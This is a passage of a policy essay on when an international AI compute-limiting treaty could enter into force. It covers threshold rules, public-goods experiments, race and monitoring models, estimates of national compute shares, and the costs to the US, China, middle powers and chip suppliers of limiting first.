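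The hardest case is when the state with the cost of 6 is also a dangerous rival with an r of 1.5. It will not sign a treaty that needs all five states, and the other four will not start one without it. They would have to pay it to join or reduce the harm it can do from outside, for example by denying it chips. The value of r should also differ between outsiders. A country without a large stock of AI chips might have an r close to zero, in which case almost nothing would be lost by starting the treaty before that country joined.

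A free-rider wants others to limit themselves while it carries on, and it would carry on even if it were certain that they would keep their word. Other states may refuse limits only because they fear being the only ones to accept them. These states would gladly limit themselves if they were sure everyone else would too. Game theorists call the second problem an assurance problem.

The free-riding problem in the example becomes an assurance problem if one uncontrolled AI system anywhere is enough to cause a disaster. Restraint is then worth 5 to each state if all five stop, and nothing if even one continues. When the other four have stopped, the fifth gets 5 − 3 = 2 by stopping too and nothing by continuing, so it prefers to stop. But a state that stops while another continues loses 3 and gains nothing. Two outcomes are therefore stable, one in which all five states stop and one in which none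 do.

A threshold of five works well for both kinds of state. It stops the free-rider from gaining by staying out, and it removes the risk of going first for the state that lacks assurance, because the treaty doesn't bind that state until the rest have signed. *Reaching for the Threshold* (2025), an article in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, focuses on the second benefit, presenting minimum participation rules as an answer to uncertainty about whether other states will cooperate.

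This difference matters for an early start. If the missing state is a free-rider, a treaty among the other four gives it what it wanted, and it has no reason to join. If it only lacked assurance, seeing four rivals stop might persuade it to join, since it would then gain 2 by following. The four would each lose 3 if they had misjudged it. Its public statements would do little to show which kind of state it is, since a free-rider would also say it was only waiting for the others.

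### What people do in experiments

Laboratory experiments show how far people behave like the states in these models. *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, 2006), later published in the American Economic Review, reports an experiment in which 164 people in Amsterdam played for money in fixed groups of four over 20 rounds. Each player received 20 points a round and could keep them or put them into a common pool. Each point in the pool earned every player in the group 0.4 points in one version and 0.65 in another.

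In the main part of the experiment, which involved 88 of the players, groups could also form an organisation whose members had to contribute all their points. Players first said whether they were willing to join. Those who were willing then learned how many others were and voted on whether to form the organisation, and a single vote against stopped it. Players who had declined to join could keep their points and still collect from the pool.

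At the lower return, an organisation of three would have given each member 23.3 points, compared with 20 if nobody contributed, and the fourth player could have earned 44 by staying out. Players who cared only about their own earnings should therefore have formed organisations of three, but 79 of the 95 organisations formed included all four players. When only three were willing to join, they usually voted against going ahead, although this left each of them more than 3 points worse off. At the higher return, two members would have been enough for an organisation to benefit its members, yet 90 of the 132 organisations formed included everyone.

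The refusals seem to have been meant to bring dropouts back. Kosfeld and colleagues describe four groups in which one player dropped out after the group had been working together. Each time, the other three rejected the smaller organisation and cut their contributions. In three of the groups the dropout came back in the next round, and in the fourth there was no next round. Over the whole experiment, the chance to form an organisation raised average contributions at the lower return from 5.0 points to 10.6. But the players had twenty rounds, and a government that stopped a compute treaty to discipline a holdout might not get a second.

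Experiments by McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund came closer to a real entry condition because players voted on the threshold. In their 2011 working paper, *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, 72 people played 20 rounds in groups of six. After the vote, each player decided whether to join while seeing how many others had joined. Contributing cost a player 10 points and gave each group member an average of 4.5 points.

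When every contribution added to the benefit, groups chose a threshold of six in 86 of 120 rounds, and the agreement formed in 82 of those. In another version, contributions beyond the third brought no further benefit, so an agreement of three was the most efficient. Groups chose that threshold in 59 rounds, but the agreement formed in only 28 of them. Members would have earned about 13.5 points instead of 10, while outsiders would have earned about 23.5. In 18 of the 31 failures, the player who blocked the agreement had voted for a threshold of three. McEvoy and colleagues argue that a dislike of unequal outcomes can explain this, since a player with that dislike is happy for three others to form an agreement but refuses to be one of the three.

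Larger groups find it harder to agree. Detemple and Kosfeld (2025), in *The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation*, repeated the Amsterdam design with 308 students in groups of four, eight and twelve. They set the payoffs so that, at every group size, an organisation became worthwhile once half the group joined. Groups of four formed an organisation in 39 percent of rounds, groups of eight in 15 percent and groups of twelve in 11 percent.

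The table compares how often an agreement took effect when everyone was in and when one player was missing. The figures from McEvoy and colleagues are for thresholds of six and five players, set before anyone joined, in the version where every contribution counted.

| Experiment | Group size | Everyone in | One player missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosfeld and colleagues, lower return | 4 | 69% | 23% |
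| Kosfeld and colleagues, higher return | 4 | 91% | 37% |
| Detemple and Kosfeld | 4 | 61% | 44% |
| Detemple and Kosfeld | 8 | 86% | 12% |
| Detemple and Kosfeld | 12 | 60% | 28% |
| McEvoy and colleagues | 6 | 95% | 79% |

Some of these cells rest on very few cases. Everyone in a group of twelve was willing only five times, and the groups of six chose a threshold of five only 14 times. Still, agreements with one player missing did best when the group had set the required number in advance. In the other two experiments, the willing players voted again after they knew who was missing, and any one of them could block the agreement. About a fifth of the players in Detemple and Kosfeld's experiment always voted against organisations that were nearly complete. That share was similar at every group size, but at least one such player was present in 42 percent of the groups of four and 90 percent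 of the groups of twelve.

So if negotiators want a treaty that can start without everyone, they should probably write the number of states required into the text rather than let members decide once they see who has stayed out. They cannot rule out a second vote altogether, because national parliaments still have to ratify the treaty and may add their own conditions, as some US senators tried to do with the Chemical Weapons Convention.

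McEvoy and colleagues also compare their groups' efficiency with that of Kosfeld and colleagues' groups, reporting 87.5 percent when everyone was needed against 60.5 percent. The two figures use different scales. A group that never cooperated would score about 37 percent on the McEvoy scale and roughly zero on the Kosfeld scale. Correcting for this lowers the McEvoy result to about 80 percent of the possible gain, which is still higher than the Kosfeld result. Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm's *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* was less encouraging. Few players joined when the rules made members act for the full benefit of all members, as the pessimistic theory predicts.

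None of these experiments included a race. An outsider earned more than the members but could not use its lead to harm them. People who rejected a profitable agreement because someone else would gain more from it might be even less willing to accept one that left a military rival free to advance.

### Models of AI agreements

Recent models of AI agreements do include a race, but usually between two countries, so they are more useful for judging whether the United States and China could agree than for deciding how many other states to wait for. Much of the debate is about whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma (the two-player form of the free-riding problem) or an assurance problem.

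*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either pause or race towards superintelligence, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if they race. Whether they race or pause depends on how far ahead one state is, how much the winner gains over the loser, how uncertain both are that superintelligence can be built, and how bad they think a loss of control would be. Earlier models often treated a catastrophe as no worse than losing the race. This model allows it to be much worse, which leads to four possible situations.

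When both states fear a catastrophe enough, each pauses regardless of what the other does. The treaty then hardly needs an entry condition, and both states would waive it if they could. If they fear a catastrophe somewhat less, both prefer a joint pause to a joint race but worry that the other will cheat. This is the assurance problem, and a treaty that starts only when both have ratified suits it well. In a third case, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. A treaty that required the laggard's ratification would then never start, even though the leader was willing to pause alone.

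In the remaining situation, which Roussel and colleagues call "Preemption", both states race. This is most likely when they are nearly level, since a small burst of speed can then decide the outcome. Preemption includes the prisoner's dilemma, in which both states would prefer a joint pause, so a treaty binding both could help if each could check on the other. But it also includes cases where at least one state would rather race than accept a joint pause, and no entry condition will get that state to join.

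Roussel and colleagues think a moratorium is becoming more plausible because expert statements and opinion polls show growing concern about losing control of AI. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because their model depends on what governments believe, and a government can share its voters' concern and still think it would handle superintelligence more safely than its rival.

A treaty also has to survive after it starts, which the threshold model assumes it will. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that an AI agreement is most stable when being the first to break it adds the least to a country's chance of winning the race. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) works out how much monitoring it would take to prevent cheating.

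In Gan's example, two countries get 2.5 each if both pause and 1.0 each if both race. If one secretly advances and the other does not respond, the cheater gets 3.2 and the victim 0.6. Without monitoring, both race. Monitoring gives the victim a chance to discover the cheating in time to restart its own programme, which leaves both with 1.0. A 32 percent chance of being caught in time is enough to make cheating unattractive, even though a country that cheated would still get away with it about two times in three. At that rate, the expected payoff from cheating is 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as for keeping the agreement.

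"In time" here means before the country that is behind catches up with the paused leader. Catching up takes 12 months at the start of the pause, but both countries keep adding chips, so a country that began cheating in month 24 would need only 5.7 months. Monitoring has to be more intensive when there is less time to respond, and neither country will spend more on it than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement. In the example, monitoring costs reach that limit after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting.

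Gan chose these payoffs for illustration, so the exact dates mean little. The direction of the result is more reliable, and it matters for a treaty that caps the size of training runs but lets countries keep buying chips. Even with enough monitoring, racing remains an equilibrium, because a country that expects its rival to cheat will cheat too. Ratification by both countries would make cooperation possible but would not guarantee it.

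In the model, the closest rivals are also the hardest members to deter from cheating. If the country that is six months behind has as much compute as the leader, it can catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it then takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than the two countries in the example would accept. Yet a close rival also does the most harm if it stays outside, so it has the strongest claim to be on the list of required states. By the same logic, the problem would be worse with five countries, because the country most tempted to cheat would determine how much monitoring all five needed, and the one with the least to gain would determine how much they could agree to.

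## Which states count as major compute holders?

The United States and China are on almost every list of major compute holders. Which countries come next depends on what the treaty counts, which could be the AI chips on a country's territory, the chips its companies own, the frontier models they train, or its control over the supply of new chips. The choice matters to China too, because its share of the world's chips is small enough that a treaty that takes effect once its members hold a set percentage of those chips could easily start without it.

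### Estimates by country

Neither the American nor the Chinese government publishes a count of the AI chips on its territory, so the figures come from researchers, mainly at Epoch AI. Their latest estimate relies on customs records, which cover most chips because factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips (packaging joins the processor to its memory) before they are shipped to data centres abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which includes an allowance for the chips China makes itself, estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China, leaving about 18 percent for everyone else. The American share is rising, and reached 78 percent of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report on the same data (何 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*).

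In an older dataset of individual clusters, Epoch AI found about three quarters of the performance in the United States and 15 percent in China as of May 2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reported that Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom, all strong in traditional supercomputing, had only marginal roles. But the dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's cluster performance, according to *US vs China*, a personal website that uses it. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) also treat its Chinese figures as lower bounds. The customs estimate is the better one to use because it covers far more of the world's chips.

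A country's share of compute also depends on the unit. Epoch AI usually counts in H100-equivalents, which weight each chip by its speed relative to Nvidia's H100. China has about 10 percent of the world's compute by that measure but 18 percent of the chips, because many of its chips are slower. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch AI's data to calculate that China's share is about 11 percent when measured by the electricity the chips draw.

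Smuggling makes China's share of world compute more uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China, which implies a Chinese total of roughly 2 million. Stanford HAI (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million. If the rest of the estimate is right, the smuggling range alone puts China's share between 9 and 17 percent. Trade records also conflict. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

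### Four tests for the list

Counting chips by the country they are located in suits inspectors, who need a building to visit and a government that will let them in. This method also includes countries that host data centres for foreign companies. Stargate UAE is a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, announced in 2025, which the Emirati company G42 agreed to build and the American companies OpenAI and Oracle agreed to run. It is hard to classify because the Emirati government can give inspectors access, but the US government decides whether the site can receive more Nvidia chips.

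Hong Kong is another hard case. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in storage there because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports to the mainland. An H200 does about as many operations a second as an H100, so the stockpile equals nearly a third of China's estimated compute at the end of 2025. The chips are on Chinese territory, but nobody can train a model with them until someone installs them.

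Under an ownership test, the Abu Dhabi chips could count as American, depending on who holds title to them. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The full American share is higher, because that figure excludes SpaceX, which has the largest single AI data centre, and the smaller American cloud companies. Ownership is easier to trace than location, but a company can transfer it by selling chips to a foreign subsidiary. Ownership is also a poor guide to who uses the chips, since most frontier developers rent theirs, according to Epoch AI.

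*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) compares where companies are headquartered with where their activities take place, across 47 countries and territories. Companies based in Switzerland supply nine of the 137 elements in the report's map of the AI supply chain, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam shows the reverse pattern, with one element supplied by companies based there and four located on its territory. Liu and Turobov warn that neither link alone shows that a government is in control. A treaty could make states responsible for both their territory and their companies abroad, and these duties could overlap without harm. But an entry-into-force condition based on shares of compute has to count each chip once, so it must assign the Abu Dhabi centre to one country.

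Counting the countries that train frontier models gives the shortest list. In a chart by the writer Dror Poleg, based on Epoch AI's database of notable models, the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute. This test is the closest to what the treaty would limit, but it covers only past training. According to Epoch AI, most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers. A country with no record of frontier training could therefore have plenty of suitable chips in use for other work, and could switch them to training after its rivals had stopped.

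The tests can give very different answers when Chinese firms rent chips abroad. If a Chinese firm rents from an American cloud company in Malaysia, the chips count for Malaysia by location, for the United States by ownership and for China by training. The compute policy researcher Lennart Heim explains in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that users can reach a data centre from anywhere, so firms targeted by export controls can still use chips they could not import. Epoch AI leaves these rentals out of its smuggling estimate because American rules generally permit them. China therefore has access to more compute than its share by location suggests, although the United States could cut off the rented compute.

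The list is very different if it is based on control of the supply chain. Taiwan is on it because of TSMC, the Netherlands because of ASML, and South Korea because of the memory makers SK Hynix and Samsung. Japan makes much of the other equipment and many of the materials. None of the four has a large share of the world's AI chips, but no other company offers advanced packaging at a scale similar to TSMC's. Koopmanschap and Barten think that members of an agreement could halt all production of new chips if tracking failed.

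These countries have little AI training of their own to limit. The treaty needs their factory records and export controls, which they could provide under a separate agreement before or after the treaty starts. Making their ratification a condition of entry into force would give each of the four a veto. Taiwan would pose a further problem, because most governments, including the American one, do not formally recognise it as a state. It joined the World Trade Organization as a "separate customs territory", and the IAEA inspects its reactors under an agreement that includes the United States. China might accept a similar arrangement for chips, but would be very unlikely to accept a list that named Taiwan among the states that must ratify.

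| Test | Who is on the list | US-run centre in Abu Dhabi | Chinese firm renting US-owned chips in Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | US, China, then host countries | UAE | Malaysia |
| Ownership | US, then China | Depends on who holds title | US |
| Training | US and China | US, if a US firm trains there | China |
| Supply chain | Taiwan, Netherlands, South Korea, Japan, US | Not counted | Not counted |

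The best starting point for deciding which countries the treaty should wait for is to identify those that train AI models, then check for others that have enough chips to begin. The location of the chips is a better basis for deciding which countries to inspect.

### When a share becomes a veto

Suppose a treaty enters into force once the states that have ratified it hold a given share of the world's compute. If a state with share s stays out, the others can hold at most 1 − s, so that state can block the treaty from entering into force whenever the threshold is above 1 − s.

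In round numbers, the United States holds 75 percent of compute, China 15 percent and all others 10 percent. With these shares, the United States has a veto if the treaty's entry-into-force threshold is above 25 percent, and China only if it is above 85 percent. At 55 percent, the figure in the Paris Agreement, the United States could bring the treaty into force without any other major holder, while all other countries together could not. Under the customs figures, China would have a veto only above 90 percent.

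| Measure | US | China | Others | China has a veto above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute added since 2022 | 72% | 10% | 18% | 90% |
| Performance of known clusters, May 2025 | 75% | 15% | 10% | 85% |
| Electrical power | – | 11% | – | 89% |
| Number of chips | – | 18% | – | 82% |

At a threshold of 86 percent, China would have a veto under two of these four measures, so the choice of unit could decide whether the treaty had to wait for China. States would also have to report their chips before the treaty was binding. A government that wanted a veto would have a reason to report every chip, while one with secret clusters would have a reason to underreport.

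Another problem with setting the threshold high enough to require China is that smaller holders could then block the treaty. On the customs figures, the United States and China together hold 82 percent of the world's compute. With a threshold of 91 percent, the treaty could not take effect without China, but it would also need countries holding half of the remaining 18 points. At 95 percent, it would need countries holding 13 of those 18 points, and any group of smaller holders with more than 5 percent of the world's compute could stop it.

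A percentage threshold can require both the United States and China, and nobody else, only if it is above 100 percent minus China's share and no higher than the two countries' combined share. Such a threshold exists only when China has more compute than all the countries outside the pair put together. In the round shares, China has 15 percent and those other countries have 10, so any threshold above 85 and up to 90 percent would work. In the customs figures, China has 10 percent and the others have 18, so no threshold works. A drafter who wants a treaty that waits for those two countries should name them, as the NPT named its three nuclear powers, and use percentages only for how many others must join.

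### How quickly a list goes out of date

The test-ban treaty's list of 44 states has not changed since 1996. A fixed list of major compute holders would go out of date much sooner because AI computing power is growing so quickly. Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The total stock grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

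At that rate, the chips that exist on the day a treaty opens for signature make up at most 38 percent of the world's compute a year later (1 ÷ 2.6) and 15 percent after two years. After seven years, the time the Kyoto Protocol took to enter into force, they would make up about a tenth of one percent. The new chips can also go to different countries than the existing ones. If a country has 1 percent of the world's compute and its stock grows fivefold a year while the world's grows 2.6-fold, its share passes 7 percent in three years.

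In the third quarter of 2026, a single supplier, Broadcom, shipped Google's TPU chips with the computing power of 2 million H100s, about as much as all of China had at the end of 2025.

It is hard to predict which countries will gain a larger share of AI compute. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 percent as much by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. Europe 2031 nevertheless assumes that China's share will rise to around 15 percent by 2031, while Europe will have 5 percent and the other countries outside the United States will have 11 percent. China would still have slightly less than Europe and those other countries combined, so a percentage threshold still could not single out the two leaders.

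Negotiators could instead write a rule for revising the list. A technical body might recalculate the shares each year, adding any state that had passed 2 percent and dropping any that had fallen below it. The IAEA's board similarly designates the members most advanced in nuclear technology for some of its seats each year. Such a rule would avoid the trouble outdated figures caused in the Kyoto Protocol.

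But if the list of major holders can change, so can the requirements for entry into force. The Ballast Water Management Convention, a shipping treaty adopted in 2004, needed ratification by 30 states with 35 percent of the world's merchant tonnage. By late 2015 it was so close that the International Maritime Organization had to check whether changes in the fleet had already put it over the tonnage threshold. They had not, and the convention entered into force only in September 2017. AI compute grows far faster than shipping. A treaty could be one ratification short in March and two short in April because a new country had crossed the 2 percent threshold. A country could even buy chips partly to get onto the list.

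It would be safer to set the list of states needed for entry into force when the treaty is signed, and later revise only the list of states that must accept inspections. Entry into force would still depend on any state on the first list that had since fallen behind in compute, which is one more reason to keep that list short.

### Algorithmic progress and small holders

Shares of compute help identify major holders only if a country needs a large share to build a dangerous model. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set performance records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports this from Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes the low training compute to rapid progress in algorithms.

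An H100 can sustain 10^15 operations a second, so about 12,000 of them can finish 10^26 operations in 100 days. These chips would have cost about $375 million in 2025, which dozens of governments could afford, and they make up 0.07 percent of the world's compute. A data centre holding them would be only a little larger than the smallest that satellites reliably detect. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which Epoch AI puts at 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, would be more than big enough for that computation.

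*backslashN's Shortform* (2026) treats Kaplan's figure as very bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute, because trailing developers outside the monitoring might soon have enough. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. Kaplan's statement covers most Claude models, and the largest may well have used more. Nesov guesses that the model Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 operations and that new methods found in 2026 cut the compute needed to about a third, so matching it would still take about 10^26.

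The longer trend is better established than these guesses, though estimates of its speed vary. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling had halved about every eight months, a gain of nearly threefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a later study by Ho and others, put the gain at about sixfold a year. The compute needed for a given result would fall from 10^26 operations to 10^24, the ceiling in the draft by Scher and colleagues, in about four and a half years at the slower rate or just over two and a half at the faster one. For this reason, the Scher draft lets members change the limits after it takes effect and also restricts research on algorithms.

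Small holders may not get the full benefit of these gains. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many algorithmic improvements do little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In Davidson's invented example, a method saves 10 percent at 10^20 operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. The compute needed for a fixed capability would then fall more slowly as it approached the scale that small countries can afford.

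Finding better algorithms also takes compute, because researchers have to test their ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli 2026) uses a model in which software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. In this model, a country with the same researchers as its rival but a tenth of the compute would progress at about 35 percent of the rival's speed (0.1^0.45), though it could catch up faster by copying published methods. A treaty that limits only single training runs would do little to slow research on algorithms, since a developer can run thousands of small experiments below the limit.

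Some developers have started looking for a measure other than FLOP. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan welcomes the data but points out that loss does not capture reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and gets feedback. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capabilities index. A limit on loss alone could push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could bring its own safety risks. Anthropic would rather combine tests of finished models with outside evaluators who can see inside the companies. That may suit companies that agree to cooperate, but while inspectors can look for chips, they cannot test a model they do not know exists.

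How many countries the treaty must include depends on the danger it is meant to prevent. If states mainly fear falling behind a rival, the large holders still matter most, because they can use the same algorithms with far more chips. If a model with a certain level of ability is dangerous in anyone's hands, the treaty must include more countries as the compute needed to build one falls. Scher and colleagues expect that an agreement between the United States and China without worldwide enforcement would hold for perhaps a couple of years before the next closest developer caught up. The two countries could start the treaty without the smaller holders, but would have about that long to bring them in.

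## What would a country gain or lose by limiting itself first?

A country that brought a compute treaty into force for itself would have to stop its largest training runs while every other country stayed free to continue. The countries that first brought the Treaty of Tlatelolco into force for themselves gave up much less, because they had no nuclear weapons. The United States would give up its lead in AI, and China would give up its chance of overtaking it. Middle powers such as the United Kingdom and Japan would give up little. The countries that supply chips have hardly any training to limit, but they could slow training in other countries.

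### How long a lead lasts

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both halted, without worldwide enforcement, they estimate that developers elsewhere might catch up in a couple of years. They took both figures from charts that compare countries' best models over time, made by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The figures measure the time needed to reach today's frontier, and they say it is unclear how far beyond that superintelligence lies.

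Newer estimates are similar. Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a rival's outputs).

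Other sources report the gap as a percentage, which makes it look much smaller. Caixin Global (2026) gives Stanford's figure of 2.7 percent, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives about 3 percent for October. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimates of 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June. These percentages measure differences in performance and can't be converted into months at a fixed rate. Estimates in months also depend on the method. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* points out that companies release models weeks or months apart and two models rarely have the same score, so an analyst has to pick the nearest model above or below, or fit a smooth curve.

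Suppose American developers are seven months ahead of Chinese developers and both are advancing at a steady pace. If the United States stops today and China continues, Chinese developers reach the current American level in seven months and are five months past it after a year. Without the pause, American developers would have been twelve months past it by then. The pause therefore delays the world's best model by seven months and puts China in the lead.

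| Who stops | Delay to the world's best model | Position after a year |
|---|---|---|
| United States | About 7 months | China leads by 5 months |
| China | None | United States leads by 19 months |
| Both | About 2 years | United States still leads by 7 months |
| Middle powers | None | United States still leads by 7 months |

A US limit could change the pace of Chinese developers. If they learn partly by copying American models, they would slow down once there was nothing newer to copy. But money and researchers leaving the United States could speed them up.

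The two-year figure for a joint halt may be too high. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, have been only four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. A developer in a third country could therefore train one of those models further. The cap on post-training in the draft by Scher and colleagues would not bind that country. The main thing third countries lack is compute.

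### The United States alone

Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, American companies could not train new frontier models, but they could keep running and selling the ones they have. They would lose customers gradually, as better models appeared elsewhere.

Model files and people are easy to move, unlike data centres and power stations. According to Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026), the top open-weight models take up about one terabyte each, so a whole model fits on a portable drive. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to frontier research. MIRI, the institute behind their draft, warns that a country outside the agreement would gain a great deal if even a few of them moved there.

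The draft tries to prevent this by requiring each party to make it unlawful for its people and companies to fund, host, teach or equip banned research anywhere. The United States could probably enforce that against companies, especially as it controls exports of Nvidia chips. It would find it much harder to stop a researcher from taking a job in Paris or Beijing.

If the United States paused first, other governments would learn that it took the danger seriously enough to make a sacrifice. But they could not easily tell whether it had really stopped, because a data centre running old models looks much the same from outside as one training a new model. Scher and colleagues expect China to assume that the United States is hiding chips. If it paused without foreign inspectors, the United States might therefore lose its lead without convincing anyone.

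The exit terms could make this worse. The draft requires twelve months' notice to withdraw, so even if the United States decided to leave on the first day, it would be bound until Chinese developers were about five months ahead.

### China alone

If China stopped alone, the world's best models would keep improving at the same speed. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, so a cap on training inside China would push their largest runs to places such as Malaysia. To prevent that, the Chinese government would have to apply the cap to its companies wherever they trained. It has the power to do so, but outsiders would have trouble checking, since nobody knows how many smuggled chips are in China.

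A Chinese halt would still have some effect elsewhere. Chinese companies such as Moonshot publish model files that others download and build on, so the supply of strong free models would shrink. American companies could no longer say they have to hurry because of China, though they would still be racing each other. These effects would not justify China falling a year further behind, unless it had good reason to think the United States would follow.

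### Middle powers

Middle powers would lose less by limiting themselves first because they are not going to win the AI race. American private investment in AI was close to $286 billion in 2025, and Brookings, an American think tank, expects five American companies to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026. Brookings concludes that no coalition of middle powers could come near those sums.

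If countries that do hardly any frontier training limit themselves first, the drawback is that they would prevent very little of it. The United Kingdom is a partial exception because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. A cap on training runs in British data centres would change little, since Google can train elsewhere. A ban on frontier research would directly affect DeepMind's British staff, but many of them could move to California.

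So middle powers would need a way to put pressure on the United States and China. Campaigners have drafted an agreement for this purpose that assumes no help from either country at the start. It names no required members and would take effect once the countries that joined had at least 20 percent of world GDP and 20 percent of world population. The EU, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia together produce roughly 30 percent of world GDP but have only about 9 percent of the world's people, too few to meet the population requirement. The EU and India together could narrowly meet both requirements.

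Once the agreement was in force, members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to outsiders and restrict imports of their AI services. If a country went on with dangerous research, they would add sanctions in agreed steps, up to full economic isolation. In extreme cases they could claim a right of self-defence, arguing that such research amounts to an armed attack. The hope is that each superpower would eventually decide it was better off joining the coalition against the other than staying out.

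The import limits would exert some pressure, because Europe and India are very large markets. But members would lose access to the best models, while American companies would lose only some of their customers. The United States could also offer any one member an exemption in return for leaving. Few governments would accept that training a model counts as an armed attack. The drafters concede that economic isolation may not be enough once a superpower believes superintelligence is within reach.

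Forethought, a research group, recommends nearly the opposite. It argues that the United States needs allies to beat China, so middle powers should help the Americans and ask for a share of the benefits in return. That could serve their economic interests well, but it would speed up the race that a compute treaty is meant to slow.

### The countries that supply chips

Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands could have a much larger effect than other middle powers, though it would take time. If they stopped all supplies, developers would keep the chips they already have, and 100,000 H100s can finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about twelve days. But the world's total compute would stop growing. At the present growth rate, a year without new chips would leave the world with 38 percent of the compute it would otherwise have had.

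Taiwan could cause that shortage fastest, because TSMC makes the chips. A Dutch ban on new lithography machines would work slowly, because factories would keep making chips with the machines they already have. But ASML could also withdraw the engineers who maintain those machines.

It is less clear whether any of these countries could use this power. For *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan interviewed former American and Dutch officials about the negotiations of 2022 to 2024, when the United States wanted the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling China some of its older "DUV immersion" machines. The two governments reached a deal in January 2023, and the Dutch controls followed in June. That October, the United States extended its own rules to cover less advanced Dutch machines, and the Netherlands matched them a year later. None of the former American officials Dylan interviewed mentioned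 Dutch retaliation as a reason to hold back.

ASML also depends on the United States. It builds its most advanced machines under an American licence, with a light source made in San Diego. Dylan concludes that a middle power has real leverage only if the stronger country cannot easily replace what the middle power supplies, losing it would hurt the stronger country more than the middle power, and the middle power can withstand retaliation. The Netherlands met only the first of these conditions.

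The case is a fairly good test of one country acting alone, but it does not show what four suppliers could do together, because they would be much harder to replace. But Taiwan, South Korea and Japan rely on the United States for their defence, so they would struggle to meet the third condition.

An article from Bond University in Australia is more optimistic about Dutch influence. It points out that the Netherlands accepted losses on its sales to China assuming the United States was a reliable partner, and that Donald Trump's threats over tariffs and Greenland have strained that assumption. Yet the Netherlands has since moved closer to Washington. In June 2026 it decided to join Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains, according to Asia Business Daily's *Despite ASML Dispute, Netherlands Joins U.S. AI Alliance 'Pax Silica'*.

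A supplier that restricts its sales also gives its customers a reason to replace it. China already makes small numbers of near-frontier chips without ASML's best machines, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026). Advance warning of restrictions leads to stockpiling. China's share of ASML's DUV immersion sales rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 45 percent in 2023, because ASML could keep shipping for months after the deal. A treaty with a long gap between signature and entry into force would encourage the same stockpiling.

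### Denying chips to non-parties

Countries that start early can affect those that stay out mainly through trade limits. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, sales to non-parties of AI chips or the machines that make them face a "presumption of denial", meaning they are refused unless the seller can justify an exception. Chip sales between parties have a presumption of approval. Sales of chipmaking machines need the consent of the whole Executive Council even between parties, because a country could join, build factories and then leave.

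Non-parties could still rent chips in member states, under monitoring, although Scher and colleagues suggest that members could ban this too. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that three included export controls on AI chips, but only the draft by Scher and colleagues restricted non-parties' access to cloud computing.

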